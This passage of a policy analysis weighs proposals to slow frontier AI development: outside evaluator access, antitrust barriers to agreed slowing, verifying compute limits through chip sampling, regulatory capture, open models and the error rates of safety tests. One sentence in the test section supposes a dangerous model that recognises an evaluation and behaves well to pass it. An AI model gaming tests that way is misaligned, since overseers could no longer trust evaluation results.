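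Six METR employees have used Anthropic's equipment and office space since October, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have less access and investigate specific questions. For example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

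Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. Reuters had earlier reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what outsiders could publish. The heavy redactions in METR's October assessment suggest that "narrow" redactions can still hide what readers most need.

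Six people are also very few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says they will use most of their capacity to keep up with the documents, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He still prefers having the six to having none.

Anthropic uses the same comparison with banks, and Rosenbacke and colleagues list what it leaves out. The state or an industry levy pays bank supervisors. They can move from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay AI supervisors from a common fund and have the person with the power to order a stop report to an independent body instead of the chief executive. They judge supervisors' independence by who can dismiss them and who pays their pensions.

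A supervisor with strong powers may still not use them. The Swiss regulator FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. The proposed rules would therefore also require supervisors to record each decision not to intervene.

### Antitrust law and agreed slowing

American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat a plain agreement among rivals to limit output as illegal whatever its motive. A private plaintiff who wins can recover three times its losses. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because low bids might lead to unsafe buildings. The justices held that the society could not defend a restraint by arguing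 that competition itself was dangerous.

The law also protects the public from harmful agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case. AI developers who agreed to hold back capabilities could just as easily hold back a costly safeguard, or keep prices high by releasing new models less often.

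Much of what Amodei wants is still possible under antitrust law. Companies may jointly ask Congress for a law, and each may slow down on its own. Courts usually weigh the benefits of common test standards against any harm to competition, so such standards carry much less legal risk than a shared calendar of training runs. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it would challenge an agreement, though private parties could still sue. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection because it gives companies an antitrust defence for agreements the government sponsors. Officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Either that Act or a new statute could cover an agreed pace, so antitrust law is mainly an obstacle to companies coordinating without the government.

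The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei nonetheless wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislation proceeds.

### Can anyone verify a speed limit abroad?

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this treaty as evidence that rivals can check each other. Trained models would be harder to inspect than missiles, because a company can copy one in hours and store it anywhere. The treaty also ended in 2019, after Washington accused Moscow of breaking it.

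Inspectors could count chips. The harder task is to find out what the chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could rerun part of the training and compare the results. They would not need to check every chip. If a share f of the chips at a site are doing forbidden work, and inspectors examine n chips at random, the chance of catching at least one is

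1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a tenth of the chips at a site are being used to cheat, inspectors who check 44 at random have a 99 per cent chance of detecting it. If one in a hundred is, they need to check 459 for the same chance. Both samples are small for a site with 100,000 chips, but nobody has yet run such a system between rival states, and it would require changes to the chips or their software.

Secret sites are a greater problem. A run of 10^26 operations takes 100,000 H100 chips about a month and draws about 130 megawatts, which satellites and power companies would detect. With 10,000 chips, it takes about nine months and draws 13 megawatts, no more than some factories. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the same 10,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in a month two years later. A cap of 10^24 operations would be even harder to police, since 1,000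 chips could exceed it in a month. Because of smuggling, there is also no reliable count of China's chips to start from.

A waiting period is the hardest limit to verify, because it restricts what staff do with a file, and neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's inspectors the same access as an employee. A treaty would probably have to limit chips or large training runs instead, and each government would enforce any waiting period in its own country.

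### Capture and the misuse of a stop

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office". In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that established companies with large legal teams would write the rules and keep new competitors out, and that Amodei doesn't address how to control the officials who would have the power to order a stop.

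The fear that incumbents will capture regulation is an old one. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states, licensed no new major airline in the forty years from 1938. After Congress ended that control in 1978, the FAA kept certifying aircraft and flying kept getting safer. So safety rules need not restrict entry, but industry can still capture them. The FAA later let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes.

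Anthropic's June thresholds would have exempted a company of Argil's size. They would have covered a newcomer that spent $1 billion a year on research and earned nothing, and the fixed costs of complying would be harder for that company to bear than for Anthropic. But Anthropic is also asking for stricter state laws and continued liability, which an incumbent mainly seeking protection from competitors would be unlikely to want. Concern about regulatory capture is therefore a good reason to keep developers from drafting the thresholds and to make duties grow with capability, but a weaker reason to have no rules.

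Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. The June order against Anthropic makes it easy to imagine an official withholding approval until a company dropped a policy the president disliked. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit emergency stops to a short period that only an independent body could extend, give companies a fast appeal, and require officials to publish their reasons for overruling a supervisor. These limits would help only if courts enforced them against the government as well. A power to stop work is also narrower than a power to direct it, since an agency that can only halt work can delay a good model but can't order a company to build a weapon.

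### Concentrated power and open models

If only three or four companies are allowed to build the most capable AI, they and the government that licenses them will have great power over everyone else. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* says that no company or oligopoly should control the economy or the basic architecture of society. Limits shared by today's leading companies could still preserve an oligopoly by making those companies harder to overtake. An unlimited race could also concentrate power if the winner gained a large enough lead. Which danger is greater depends on how far ahead a winner could get and how easily others could catch up. A limit on how capable models may be leaves competitors free to catch up to that limit, so it spreads power better than a restriction on who may compete.

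Rules that rely on withdrawing a dangerous model effectively forbid open release above some level of capability, since nobody can recall published weights. An open model may also have no company behind it in which to place a supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues leave it to open-model developers to say what independent challenge should look like for them. A threshold of 10^25 operations would exempt most small projects but not the largest open-weight developers, such as Meta and DeepSeek. Restricting open release would also make it harder for outsiders to examine models without the developer's permission. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised the government to monitor open models instead of restricting them, because it found too little evidence for restrictions at the time. A sensible rule would restrict publication only once tests showed a specific danger,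 and would leave weaker open models alone.

### Are the tests good enough to decide by?

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, called AI risk management "still in its infancy" and warned that premature rules could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. He thought a mature science might take decades. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, proposed that companies adopt rough commitments early, find their faults and revise them, as they do with products. The companies' habit of loosening rules just before they apply shows the weakness of that approach when those bound by a commitment can also revise it.

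Suppose 5 per cent of new frontier models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 per cent of those but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, it would stop 40 dangerous ones and 95 safe ones, so about seven in ten stops would be mistakes. Of the 865 models that passed, 10 would be dangerous. Such a test is too weak to justify permanently banning a model, but it may well justify a stop of several weeks for further tests, if a delay would do much less harm than a disaster. A dangerous model that recognised the test and behaved well would pass, so the authority would also need to look at how the developer trained the model.

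Others object that Amodei asks for too little. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. A ban would remove the temptation to approve the next model because rivals were close behind. But officials enforcing it would still have to use the same weak tests to judge, before a model was finished, whether people could control it.
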